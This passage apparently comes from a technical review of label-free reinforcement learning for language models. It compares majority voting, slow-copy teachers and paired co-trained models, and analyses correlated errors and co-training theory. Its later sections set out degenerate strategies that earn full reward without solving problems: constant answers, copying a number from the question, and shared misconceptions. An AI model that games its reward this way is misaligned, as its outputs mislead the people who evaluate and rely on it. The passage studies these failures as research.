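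Yang and colleagues reran Co-rewarding-II as a baseline for their paired models. They trained for two passes through the harder MATH problems, with 12 rollouts per question, and averaged the scores on seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

| Model | Untrained (%) | Majority voting (%) | Slow copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 41.8 |
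| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 |

The slow copy improved all four models but beat majority voting on only two, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Majority voting broke down during training on both, with accuracy collapsing on Qwen2.5-7B and declining steadily on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the two smaller models, where Yang and colleagues report no such breakdown, the slow copy scored 1.3 to 1.7 points lower than majority voting. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results would fit a method that protects against breakdown and loses some accuracy when none occurs.

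LiveCodeBench, a programming test, pulls the slow copy's averages down. Training with the slow copy left both Qwen2.5 models below their untrained scores on this test. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 21.1% to 15.4%, while majority voting raised it to 24.3%. Without LiveCodeBench, the slow copy's average lead over majority voting on Qwen2.5-7B would grow from 0.9 to 2.5 points, but it would still trail by 1.3 points on Qwen2.5-3B. In Zhang and colleagues' own results, the slow copy also scores lower than majority voting on LiveCodeBench with Qwen2.5-7B (8.3% against 15.5%), but it scores higher with Qwen2.5-3B (22.3% against 14.0%). The smaller model's low score in the rerun may therefore come from differences in training or testing.

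Yang and colleagues had an incentive to show a weak baseline, just as Zhang and colleagues had an incentive to show a strong method. Yang and colleagues also do not mention the slow copy by name when they discuss training stability. The rerun is therefore useful evidence that the accuracy gains do not carry over to every setting, but it provides little evidence about whether the slow copy collapses.

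### Three hundred steps and three thousand

A stable run of 300 steps is not strong evidence that a method prevents collapse, because collapse often comes later. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, self-agreement training on DAPO peaked between steps 400 and 600. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) combined all the settings that had made majority voting more stable and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 17,000-question version of DAPO, but accuracy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

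Step counts from different studies are not directly comparable, because a step can cover 16 questions or 128. The collapse at 1,000 steps came after about four passes through the data, while the slow-copy runs on DAPO-14k ended after just under three. Majority voting did collapse within that span in Zhang and colleagues' set-up, so the slow copy was protecting the policy from collapse there. But a well-tuned majority-voting run might also have lasted that long without collapsing.

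The schedule stretches with the planned length of training, so a longer run would not simply continue the shorter one. The teacher would follow the policy closely for many more steps. In a 300-step run, nearly a quarter of the final teacher is still the starting model, and the teacher barely moves in the last third. Part of the observed stability may therefore come from the teacher being frozen. In a 1,000-step run, less than 1% of the starting weights would remain, and in a 3,000-step run practically none would. Most of the final teacher would then consist of weights from a policy that earlier versions of the teacher had trained, and a habit would have had thousands of steps to pass between the teacher and the policy.

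## Does a separately trained model stop the collapse?

A slow copy takes its weights from the policy, so it eventually shares the policy's mistakes. A second model with its own weights doesn't inherit mistakes in this way. Yang and colleagues found that pairs of separately trained models kept improving, even where majority voting broke down. But their runs were short, and the second model adds new information only on questions where the two models disagree.

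### Two models, two votes

Yang and colleagues call their method Co-RL. The two models share no weights and never see each other's reasoning. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Both models produce 12 rollouts on each question.
2. A majority vote within each model's rollouts gives that model's answer, and a tie goes to the answer sampled first.
3. Each rollout earns 1 if it matches the other model's majority answer.
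4. GRPO updates each model separately, using advantages from its own group of rollouts.

Both votes are taken before either model is updated. Because the models exchange only final answers, they can differ in size, architecture and training history. Three or more models form a ring, each labelling for the next, so every model still has a single labeller.

Yang and colleagues tested three versions. The same-family version pairs a model with a close relative, such as a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The different-family version pairs the 3B Qwen2.5 model with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the 7B one with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Co-RL+ uses the different-family pairs but gives one model questions reworded by DeepSeek-R1. As in the slow-copy rerun, the language models trained on the harder MATH problems for two passes, with 128 questions per update.

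### Gains before and after the breakdown

The table gives average scores on the same seven benchmarks as in that rerun.

| Model | Majority voting (%) | Co-RL+ (%) | True answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL+ beat majority voting by 0.8 to 3.4 points. It also beat training on true answers for all four models. Better labels can't explain that result. With Qwen2.5-3B, even majority voting beat true answers on MATH-500, 66.4% to 64.6%. Either the runs with true answers were poorly tuned, or differences of a point or two are mostly noise.

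The gap between the paired model and majority voting is much larger at the end of training than in the benchmark results. On MATH-500, the paired model finished about 22 points ahead for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its lead in the benchmark results is only 2.0 points for the Qwen model and 4.6 for the Llama model. The benchmark scores for majority voting probably come from before its accuracy fell, as Yang and colleagues say they do for another model, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct. If so, the 22-point gap is mostly the accuracy loss that pairing avoided, and the smaller gaps measure how much pairing improves on a majority-voting run stopped before that loss.

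Majority voting did not collapse on either 3B model, although its accuracy stayed below Co-RL's for most of training. The evidence that pairing prevents collapse therefore comes from fewer models than the benchmark table suggests. It includes the two larger language models and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images. On one training set, majority voting lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score from 51.9% to 48.0%, while pairing it with InternVL3.5-8B raised the score to 54.4%.

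In the training curves that Yang and colleagues show, no paired run collapsed. However, two passes through a dataset of MATH's size take only about a hundred updates, compared with roughly 330 in the longest slow-copy runs. They also did not train on DAPO, the harder dataset on which the paraphrase check failed. Pairing has outlasted majority voting under the same conditions, but its long-run stability is less well tested than the slow copy's.

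### Is it the partner or the extra computing?

Co-RL trains two models, so a fair comparison should also train two with majority voting. Yang and colleagues trained both models in each pair separately with majority voting and gave every method eight rollouts per test question. The table shows averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC. For the pooled rows, they took one vote over all eight rollouts, four from each model.

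| Answers from | Trained separately (%) | Trained as a pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.8 | 59.9 |
| These two pooled | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| These two pooled | 69.7 | 72.3 |

Pairing scored higher in every comparison, so an extra model or a pooled vote can't explain its whole advantage. But the ten-point gain for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is doubtful. Most of it comes from GSM8K, where the separately trained model scored 65.7% with eight votes. In the main results, the same model after majority-vote training scored 77.9% on GSM8K with single answers, and voting should not lower a score that much. The two scores may come from different checkpoints.

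For the other three models, the gains were 0.3 to 3.1 points. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.0% on MATH-500 after paired training and 80.2% after separate training, so its two-point gain came from the other two benchmarks. On AMC, which has 83 problems, the gain was three more correct answers.

The budgets match only if a developer wants both models. For a developer who needs one, paired training takes about twice the budget, and Yang and colleagues did not test other ways of using that larger budget on a single model.

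### A small model that labels for a larger one

In a one-way test, Qwen2.5-3B provided the labels for Qwen2.5-7B but was not trained itself. The larger model averaged 55.8%, compared with 54.9% after majority voting and 57.4% when the two models trained together. Joint training also improved the smaller model, from 42.1% to 47.8%.

In the one-way run, the 7B model improved even though it started at 50.4%, above its labeller's 42.1%, so a policy does not necessarily fall to the level of a weaker labeller. Scattered wrong labels largely cancel within a batch, as described earlier, and the run may also have ended before the policy learned the labeller's more persistent mistakes.

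Joint training added 1.6 points, perhaps because the small model's labels became more accurate or because they kept up with the larger model's changes. Labelling with a frozen copy of the improved 3B model would help tell these explanations apart.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was a better training partner than Qwen2.5-3B. Its untrained average of 44.7% was also well below Qwen2.5-7B's, but training with it brought Qwen2.5-7B to 58.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute the better result to pairing models from different families. However, the Llama model was also slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5-3B, so the two partners differed in more than family. Adding reworded questions brought Qwen2.5-7B to only 58.3%.

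### When the partner makes the same mistakes

As with the paraphrase check, exchanging votes changes nothing on a question where both votes give the same answer, even if the two models share no weights. Any protection has to come from questions where the votes differ, or from the effect that training on those questions has on the others through parameters shared across questions.

When two equally accurate models disagree, each is right on the same number of disputed questions, so disagreement alone does not favour the correct answer. A separately trained model helps partly because the models' wrong answers often differ. A wrong label that matches none of the policy's rollouts changes nothing, while a correct label can reinforce a correct rollout. This asymmetry disappears when the models tend to make the same wrong guess.

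Yang and colleagues measured the overlap before any reinforcement learning, using one answer from each model to 500 MATH problems. Their main measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of problems on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. A kappa of 0 means that their successes and failures are unrelated, and 1 means that they succeed and fail on the same problems. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, $P_o$ was 70.6%. Chance would give about 49%, so kappa was 0.42.

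| Pair | Kappa | Exactly one right (%) | Both wrong (%) | Same wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with itself | 0.58 | 19.0 | 25.4 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-3B | 0.51 | 24.2 | 30.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 29.4 | 28.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with itself | 0.56 | 22.0 | 37.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with MiniCPM3-4B | 0.41 | 29.4 | 39.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 31.2 | 37.0 | 2.4 |

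Over all twelve pairs, kappa averaged 0.38 for models from different families and 0.53 for models from the same family or a model paired with itself, with no overlap between the two groups. This gap understates the difference that matters in training, because a majority vote removes much of a model's disagreement with itself.

Kappa counts two different wrong answers as agreement, although only a shared wrong answer can mislead both models. The last column is more informative about shared wrong answers, and it tracks model family less closely. Qwen2.5-3B gave the same wrong answer as MiniCPM3-4B exactly as often as it repeated its own. A developer choosing a partner model should therefore measure how often the two models share wrong answers, rather than rely on them coming from different makers.

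### Does more disagreement bring larger gains?

At the end of training, the two models' votes agreed on an average of 79.8% of problems in the same-family version, 68.4% in the different-family version and 60.4% in Co-RL+, across the four language models. A single model that labels its own rollouts agrees with itself on 100% of problems by construction.

Across twelve runs, three for each model, the runs with lower final agreement gained more over majority voting. The correlation was 0.88 after allowing for differences between the models. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that diversity improves performance.

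The correlation supports the view that diversity helps, but does not isolate diversity as the cause. Each model contributes only three points, which differ by the same changes in method for every model. The correlation would still be high if changing partners and adding rewritten questions helped for some other reason while also lowering agreement. A stronger test would vary the overlap between partners while keeping their accuracy and the training questions fixed.

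Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They trained seven- to nine-billion-parameter models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models gained more when the two models' mistakes were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between labeller and student. The training was ordinary supervised learning with fixed labels, so the result does not transfer directly to Co-RL. But it suggests that different mistakes help, and that a raw correlation can greatly exaggerate the benefit.

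### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on HELM, which had four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

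Open-ended math questions look much safer. Yang and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were both wrong, they gave the same answer only about 6% of the time. These models and questions differ from those on the leaderboards, but wrong answers coincide more often when there are only a few options to choose from.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found the same pattern with four much larger models from different developers. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA science questions and 14.3% of ten-option MMLU-Pro questions, so a unanimous answer on MMLU-Pro would often be wrong. Their votes were much more useful in mathematics. When Liu used them to choose among 12 candidate solutions to each AIME 2024 problem, 17 of the 30 choices were correct, compared with 11 for the generating model's own majority vote. Liu did no training in this test,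 so the result shows that another model's vote can be a better label, but not how long it would stay better during training.

More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after accounting for shared developers and architectures. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared models of similar accuracy from different developers. They counted different wrong answers as disagreement and corrected for the agreement that high accuracy produces.

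Newer models show strong overlap too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Five smaller open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.20. For $n$ judges with average error correlation $\rho$, the effective number of independent judges is

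$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

so the three frontier models were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of that correlation, because accurate models will all seem to fail on the same mislabelled questions. For example, if 3% of labels were wrong and three judges each made independent errors on 5% of questions, each would appear about 92% accurate, and their errors would seem to correlate at 0.33. Randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation for the open-weight models, but those models make many more real mistakes, so wrong labels affect their correlation less.

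The family effect that Yang and colleagues found is not universal. Hossain and colleagues found that models of the same family had more similar errors on one dataset but not on another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between different models, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, although an event that surprises every forecaster produces a shared error even if the models have no flaw in common.

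Using more models doesn't remove the overlap in their errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 frontier models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more than their pairwise correlations predicted. The excess remained even with only one model per provider. The models may not all have given the same wrong answer, but no partner from the group would have supplied a correct label on those questions.

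### What if models become more alike?

As models become more alike, their votes agree more often, and Co-RL gets closer to ordinary self-agreement. If both models have accuracy $a$ and their errors correlate at $\rho$, then when one is wrong, the other is right with probability

$$P(\text{partner right}\mid\text{policy wrong})=a(1-\rho)$$

Greater accuracy can offset a higher correlation between the partner and the policy. With an accuracy of 60% and a correlation of 0.38, the partner is right on 37% of the policy's mistakes. With an accuracy of 92% and a correlation of 0.56, the figures for the three frontier judges, the partner is right on 40%.

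That comparison makes the frontier models look better than they should, because training is useful mainly on questions they often get wrong. If the correlation stayed at 0.56 on questions they answered with 60% accuracy, the partner would be right on only 26% of the questions the other model got wrong. At a correlation of 0.9, it would be right on 6%. These figures are based on single answers and assume that correlation doesn't depend on accuracy, so they only illustrate the trend.

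A less capable partner might help preserve disagreement. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges, and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the most accurate majority vote on that dataset came from the three highly correlated frontier models, at 93.3%, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group. Independent errors are useful only if the labels are also accurate enough. The joint training of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B shows that a weaker partner can help, but not how large the capability gap can become before the weaker model's labels do more harm than good.

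### Do the two models drift together?

The reward pushes paired models towards agreement. In the two-model theory described earlier, nearly every pair ends up in complete agreement on each question, with both models right or both wrong. The published runs did not reach complete agreement. Different-family pairs still disagreed on almost a third of problems at the end, though same-family pairs quickly reached high agreement. The vision-language pair also stayed well below full agreement, while the labels its models exchanged became more accurate.

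These measurements rule out complete convergence during the runs, but they can't show whether shared mistakes became more common, because agreement rises both when the models learn the right answer and when they adopt the same wrong one. Rising label accuracy suggests that correct answers account for most of the increase in agreement, but shared mistakes could have increased too.

Yang and colleagues report the rate of shared wrong answers only before training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that could track it during training. Repeated answers from two models are paired, and the score is the share of pairs with at least one wrong answer in which both models give the same wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B before training, the single-answer data imply a score of about 3%. A steady rise during training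 would reveal harmful drift even while accuracy was still improving. Computing the score requires true answers, but a small labelled sample would be enough.

Earlier work on image recognition gives a reason to expect drift. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019) studied Co-teaching, in which two networks choose training examples for each other from data with some wrong labels. On images of handwritten digits, the networks' outputs gradually converged, and the method came to resemble one network choosing its own examples.

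*Diverse Cotraining Makes Strong Semi-Supervised Segmentor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem when two networks labelled the regions of images for each other. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights became very similar. Using different architectures or input formats kept them more distinct and improved the results. The paper's bound on the error also tightens as the networks' predictions differ more. Co-RL, whose project lead is Li, applies this idea to language models. However, both image networks also trained on some correctly labelled images, whereas Co-RL uses no correct labels.

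Reinforcement learning does not always make separately trained models more alike. Hossain and colleagues trained three open-weight models as judges with GRPO, and the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. Those models did not label for one another, so the result does not test whether doing so, as in Co-RL, makes models more alike. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that models and evaluators that develop together may adapt to each other while their performance by independent standards stalls or declines.

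Yu and colleagues kept their two networks different from each other by training only on examples where the predictions differed. In Co-RL, that rule would skip every question on which the votes agree, so the models would not directly reinforce a shared mistake. It would also discard 60% to 80% of the questions by the end of training, including many with correct labels. Yang and colleagues do not report testing it.

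## Which degenerate answers still earn full reward?

Every check described so far gives full reward to some wrong strategy. Two sources can agree because both solve the problem or because both always answer 0, and the reward is 1 either way. But a wrong strategy is a danger only if training can reach it from a pretrained model, which depends largely on the answers the policy already samples.

Rahman and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with the same majority-vote reward. Always answering 0 would have earned full reward in every run, but the results depended heavily on the starting model. The instruction-tuned version stayed flat or got worse. The base version improved modestly if they had first fine-tuned it on solutions with full reasoning, and it improved most if they had also continued its pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning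 on the same problems with the reasoning removed brought no such gain.

### Five strategies

The table covers five wrong strategies. Self-agreement gives full reward to all of them, so it has no column. The reward entries follow from the definitions and assume the policy always follows its strategy. The last column is a judgement based on the experiments.

| Strategy | Paraphrase check | Slow copy | Co-trained model | Frozen model | Can training reach it? |
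|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | Full at once | Full once the copy also answers 0 | Full only if both models always answer 0 | Share of labels equal to 0 | Yes, seen under self-agreement |
| Answer 0 to numerical questions and A to multiple choice | Full if the rewrite keeps the format | Full once the copy does the same | Full only if both models do the same | Share of labels that are 0 or A in the matching format | Probably, but untested |
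| Return the largest number in the question | Full if the same number stays largest | Full once the copy does the same | Full only if both models do the same | Share of labels equal to that number | Possible, but not observed |
| Make a mistake that the labeller shares | Full if both wordings trigger it | Full from the start | Full from the start | Full from the start | Yes, the policy may start there |
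| Give the true answer plus one | Full at once | Full once the copy does the same | Full only if both models do the same | Almost none if the labeller is accurate | Very unlikely |

### Always answering 0

Yang and colleagues give a training question that asks how many vertical asymptotes the graph of y = 2/(x² + x − 6) has. The denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −3, so the answer is 2. In the reworded version, the same function describes the temperature of a chemical reaction over time. A policy that always answers 0 gives the same wrong answer to both versions, so it passes the paraphrase check.

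A slowly updated copy of the model rewards answering 0 to every question only after the copy has learned to do the same, and a co-trained partner does so only after adopting the same constant answer. If one co-trained model always answered 0 and the other always answered 1, neither would earn any reward, so neither would change.

When the labeller is frozen, a model that always gives the same answer earns an average reward equal to the share of labels that match it. If 5% of the labels are 0, always answering 0 earns 0.05. On multiple-choice questions with labels spread evenly over four options, always answering A earns 0.25.

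On the numerical questions, working through the problems earns more reward than always answering 0 if the worked answers match the labels more than 5% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, the worked answers have to match more than 25% of the time to earn more than always answering A. Random guessing earns no more than always answering A when the labels are balanced, and less when A is the most common label. If 40% of the labels are A, always answering A earns 0.40 and random guessing earns 0.25.

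If the questions are far too hard for the policy, giving the same answer to every question can therefore earn more reward than trying to solve them, even with a frozen labeller. The reward would still be low, which would reveal the failure.

Training under self-agreement can reach this strategy, as the boxed zeros show. The evidence is weaker for the other checks. Training with the paraphrase check collapsed on DAPO-14k, but the boxed zero that Zhang and colleagues print comes from majority voting, so the paraphrase run may have settled on something else. None of the slow-copy or co-trained runs described earlier ended in a constant answer.

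### An answer that depends only on the format

Suppose the training set also contains the asymptote question as multiple choice, with the options A: 1, B: 2, C: 3 and D: 4. A policy whose answers depend only on the question's format, not its content, answers 0 to the open question and A to this one, and both answers are wrong.

On a mixed training set, a policy that gives one constant answer per format is a more plausible end state than one that gives the same answer to everything. A grading program that looks for a letter may reject a 0, so a policy that always answered 0 could lose its reward on the multiple-choice questions. Using a separate constant for each format avoids that loss. Against a frozen labeller, this strategy earns the average of the two constants' shares of the labels, which is 0.15 with equal numbers of both formats and the label frequencies above.

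A policy that answers A to every multiple-choice question and 0 to every numerical one still earns full reward from the paraphrase check, as long as the paraphrase keeps the question's format. Changing the format would expose this policy, because it would answer A to one version and 0 to the other. But the change would also penalise a policy that correctly answered B to one version and 2 to the other, unless the grading program treated those answers as equivalent.

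The collapse Zhang and colleagues recorded looks tied to a format, because the collapsed model still scored about 50% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Most of its questions have ten options, so giving the same letter every time would have scored about 10%. Training the same model on an entropy reward instead, until it collapsed, lowered its score from 50.2% to 28.1%. So "always answers 0" means that the model answers 0 where a mathematics question calls for a boxed answer.

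That model trained only on mathematics, so its training gave it no chance to start favouring one answer letter. Hwang and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions whose answers settled early pushed the answers to other questions towards the same letter. But Yang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of prompts and tested them on MMLU, an older four-option multiple-choice benchmark. The score rose from 63.2% to 65.8% with a co-trained partner and to 63.8% with majority voting, so neither run ended with the same letter for every question. A long run on equal numbers of numerical and multiple-choice questions would be a better test, because both habits would have time to form.

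### A shortcut that rewording preserves

Another question from Yang and colleagues' training set asks for the length of the shortest angle bisector of a triangle with AB = AC = 14 and BC = 26. The correct answer is 3√3. In the reworded version, a city plans a path across a triangular park with sides of 14, 14 and 26 metres. A policy that returns the largest number in the question answers 26 both times. It also gives matching answers on the asymptote question, where the largest number is 6 in both versions.

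A good rewrite helps the shortcut of answering with the largest number in the problem. A rewriter can seldom change the quantities without changing the answer, so a faithful rewrite usually keeps the same largest number. Yang and colleagues checked 300 pairs and found that every rewrite kept the correct answer. Most put the problem in a concrete setting and roughly doubled its length. The shortcut fails only when the new setting introduces a larger number, such as a year.

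This strategy would also be harder to notice than a constant answer, because its answers vary from question to question and look plausible.

No study described here reports a policy that learned to copy a number from the question. A policy could learn this only if it already sampled such answers and they won the vote on many questions. This could happen, because a number from the question might well be the most common wrong answer to a hard problem. In practice, policies may learn to give a constant answer instead, because that doesn't require reading the question, but this is a guess.

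There is better evidence that reinforcement learning in general can separate answers from reasoning. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with true answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so after 302. They then had OpenAI's o3 judge whether each response's reasoning supported its final answer, and the Llama model's correct answers were supported much less often. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the Llama model had memorised many answers. Memorising eight correct answers is different from applying one wrong rule to thousands of questions, but in both cases the model earns reward for an answer that its reasoning did not produce.

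### A mistake that both sources make

Suppose a question asks for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 40 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. The correct answer is 48 km/h, because the car spends more time at the lower speed, but 50 is a tempting mistake. It is just as tempting when the question is reworded to be about a cyclist. If the labeller also answers 50, the policy earns full reward for 50 and none for 48.

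A wrong answer still earns full reward if the partner model makes the same mistake, even if that partner is frozen or comes from another company. Yang and colleagues call this case "wrong-agreement" and describe it as the one a majority vote cannot detect. It was rare in their open-ended mathematics problems before training.

The policy may already prefer the wrong answer at the start, so training only has to turn that preference into near certainty. Once a co-trained pair has settled on the wrong answer, it stays there, because if one model occasionally gives the right answer, the other's label trains it back toward the wrong one.

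The corrupted-label experiment by Rahman and colleagues is in effect a direct test, because its wrong labels were the model's own most common mistakes. On mathematics, the Llama model's training reward rose almost identically whatever the share of corrupted labels, so the model learned its own mistakes about as easily as the right answers. The Qwen models earned less reward as that share grew. How easily training reinforces a mistake therefore seems to depend on both the model and the label.

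Unlike a constant answer, a misconception about average speed affects only questions on average speed, and the policy can keep improving on others. Accuracy would level off below 100%, but it need not collapse. This makes the problem harder to detect, because accuracy can also level off in a healthy run on difficult questions.

### The true answer plus one

A policy could also solve every problem correctly and then add one. It would answer 3 to the asymptote question and 49 to the question about the car. All its rollouts would agree, and so would its answers to reworded questions. It would earn almost nothing against an accurate frozen labeller, because its answers would match the labels only where the labeller was also one too high.

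Training could not plausibly lead a model to answer with the true answer plus one under any check. The model would have to solve the problem and then add a pointless step. A pretrained model that can solve the problem will give the true answer far more often than the altered one, so the altered answer loses the vote.

Milder versions are realistic. A model may write the same percentage sometimes as 0.25 and sometimes as 25, or switch between degrees and radians for an angle. An agreement reward can strengthen whichever convention is more common in its samples, even if the answer key uses the other. This is the least harmful of the five failures because the model can still solve the problem, and a handful of labelled examples would show how to convert its answers.

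### When does agreement imply accuracy?

Researchers worked out conditions under which agreement is good evidence of accuracy long before anyone trained language models this way. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, considered tasks such as deciding whether a web page is the home page of a university course. Each page comes with two sources of evidence, or views: the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. They proved that an algorithm can learn the right classification from unlabelled pages and one rough initial predictor, under four conditions:

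- Either view alone is enough to determine the correct label.
- Given the correct label, the two views are independent. Among course pages, for example, the words in the links reveal nothing about the words on the page.
- The initial predictor, which uses one view, is weakly useful. It labels at least a share ε of the pages positive, and those pages are truly positive more often than pages in general, by at least ε.
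- An algorithm can learn the right rule for the other view from labels that contain random errors.

Independence matters most because it makes the initial predictor's mistakes act as random noise for an algorithm that uses only the other view. Random noise averages out, as random reward errors did in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. The requirement of weak usefulness rules out constant predictors. A predictor that labels every page positive selects all the pages, so its selections are truly positive exactly as often as pages in general.

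Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-Training*, asked how much the disagreement between two predictors reveals about their errors. Their bound covers any fixed number of classes, allows predictors to abstain, and accounts for estimating disagreement from a finite sample. The central idea is easiest to see with two classes, no abstentions and unlimited data. Let $F$ and $G$ be the predictions from the two views and $Y$ the true label. Suppose that $F$ and $G$ are independent given $Y$, and that

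$$\min_u P(F=u) > P(F\neq G)$$

so that $F$ gives even its rarer label more often than it disagrees with $G$. Then either $F$ or $F$ with its two labels swapped has an error rate of at most $P(F\neq G)$. If the predictors disagree on 10% of examples and $F$ uses each label at least 20% of the time, for instance, then $F$ or its reversal is right on at least 90%.

The proof is short. Take all the examples with true label $y$, and let $m(y)$ be the label that $F$ gives most often among them. By independence,

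$$P(F=G\mid y)=\sum_u P(F=u\mid y)\,P(G=u\mid y)\;\le\; P(F=m(y)\mid y)$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Averaging over the true labels gives

$$P(F\neq G)\;\ge\;P(F\neq m(Y))$$

If $m$ takes different values on the two classes, it is either the true labeling or its reversal, and the bound follows. If $m$ takes the same value on both, $F$ is nearly constant and gives its rarer label no more often than it disagrees with $G$. The condition on $F$ excludes this second case.

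The last inequality holds for any number of possible answers, so we can use it to classify the five strategies. When two independent sources agree completely, $F$ must equal $m(Y)$, so the answer depends only on the true answer. Three of the wrong strategies have this form, so independence cannot exclude them. Always answering 0 makes $m$ a constant. Answering 0 or A by format makes $m$ depend only on whether the true answer is a number or a letter. Adding one makes $m(y)=y+1$. Requiring predictors to use every label excludes the constant and the format rule, and a few labelled examples reveal the strategy of adding one.

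The true answer doesn't determine the largest number in the question, because two questions with the same answer can contain different numbers. Nor does it determine the answer a misconception produces, because a misconception can affect one problem whose answer is 48 and not another with the same answer. Sources that agree completely on such answers must share something besides the true answer, which independence rules out.

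This analysis is useful only when many questions share the same few answers. If every question in the training set had a different answer, the true answer would identify the question, so any rule for answering would be a function of the true answer. Two sources could then satisfy independence, agree completely and be wrong about everything. The theory therefore suits multiple choice better than open-ended mathematics, although models also share wrong answers most often on multiple choice.

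### Which conditions do the checks break?

A faithful paraphrase satisfies the requirement that either view alone determines the answer, but the two views are not independent. Both wordings contain the same quantities and require the same steps, and the same policy answers both. If the policy gets one wording wrong, it is more likely to get the other wrong too, even among questions with the same true answer.

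When two models read the same question, any independence between them has to come from differences in the models themselves. Sibling models have fewer differences because they share much of their training data and design. Even models from different companies tend to fail on the same problems. Training each model on the other's labels then adds further dependence at every step. A slow copy of the policy is a more extreme case, since it starts with the policy's own weights.

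The requirement that excludes trivial predictors is met at the start, because a pretrained model that solves a fair share of its problems is not constant, but none of the rewards in the table enforces it during training. Dasgupta and colleagues prove what agreement implies about predictors that satisfy their theorem's conditions. The theorem does not guarantee that a policy trained to agree will keep satisfying those conditions, and a policy that collapses to a constant violates this one.

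### Earlier consistency objectives

*Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) met the same problem before agreement rewards became common. It trained the language model T0 to make the same prediction when different prompts posed the same example, which is close to a paraphrase check, though it used no reinforcement learning. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points. Training directly on the unlabelled test examples worked about as well as training on a much larger separate set.

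Giving every example the same label would have made the predictions perfectly consistent. The gain on RTE shows that training can improve a model even when this degenerate solution exists, as training with majority voting also does early on.

The other line of work tried to read what a model knows from its internal activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which turns each yes/no question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". A small classifier, called a probe, reads the model's activations on each text and outputs a probability that the text is true. Training uses no labels and minimises

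$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

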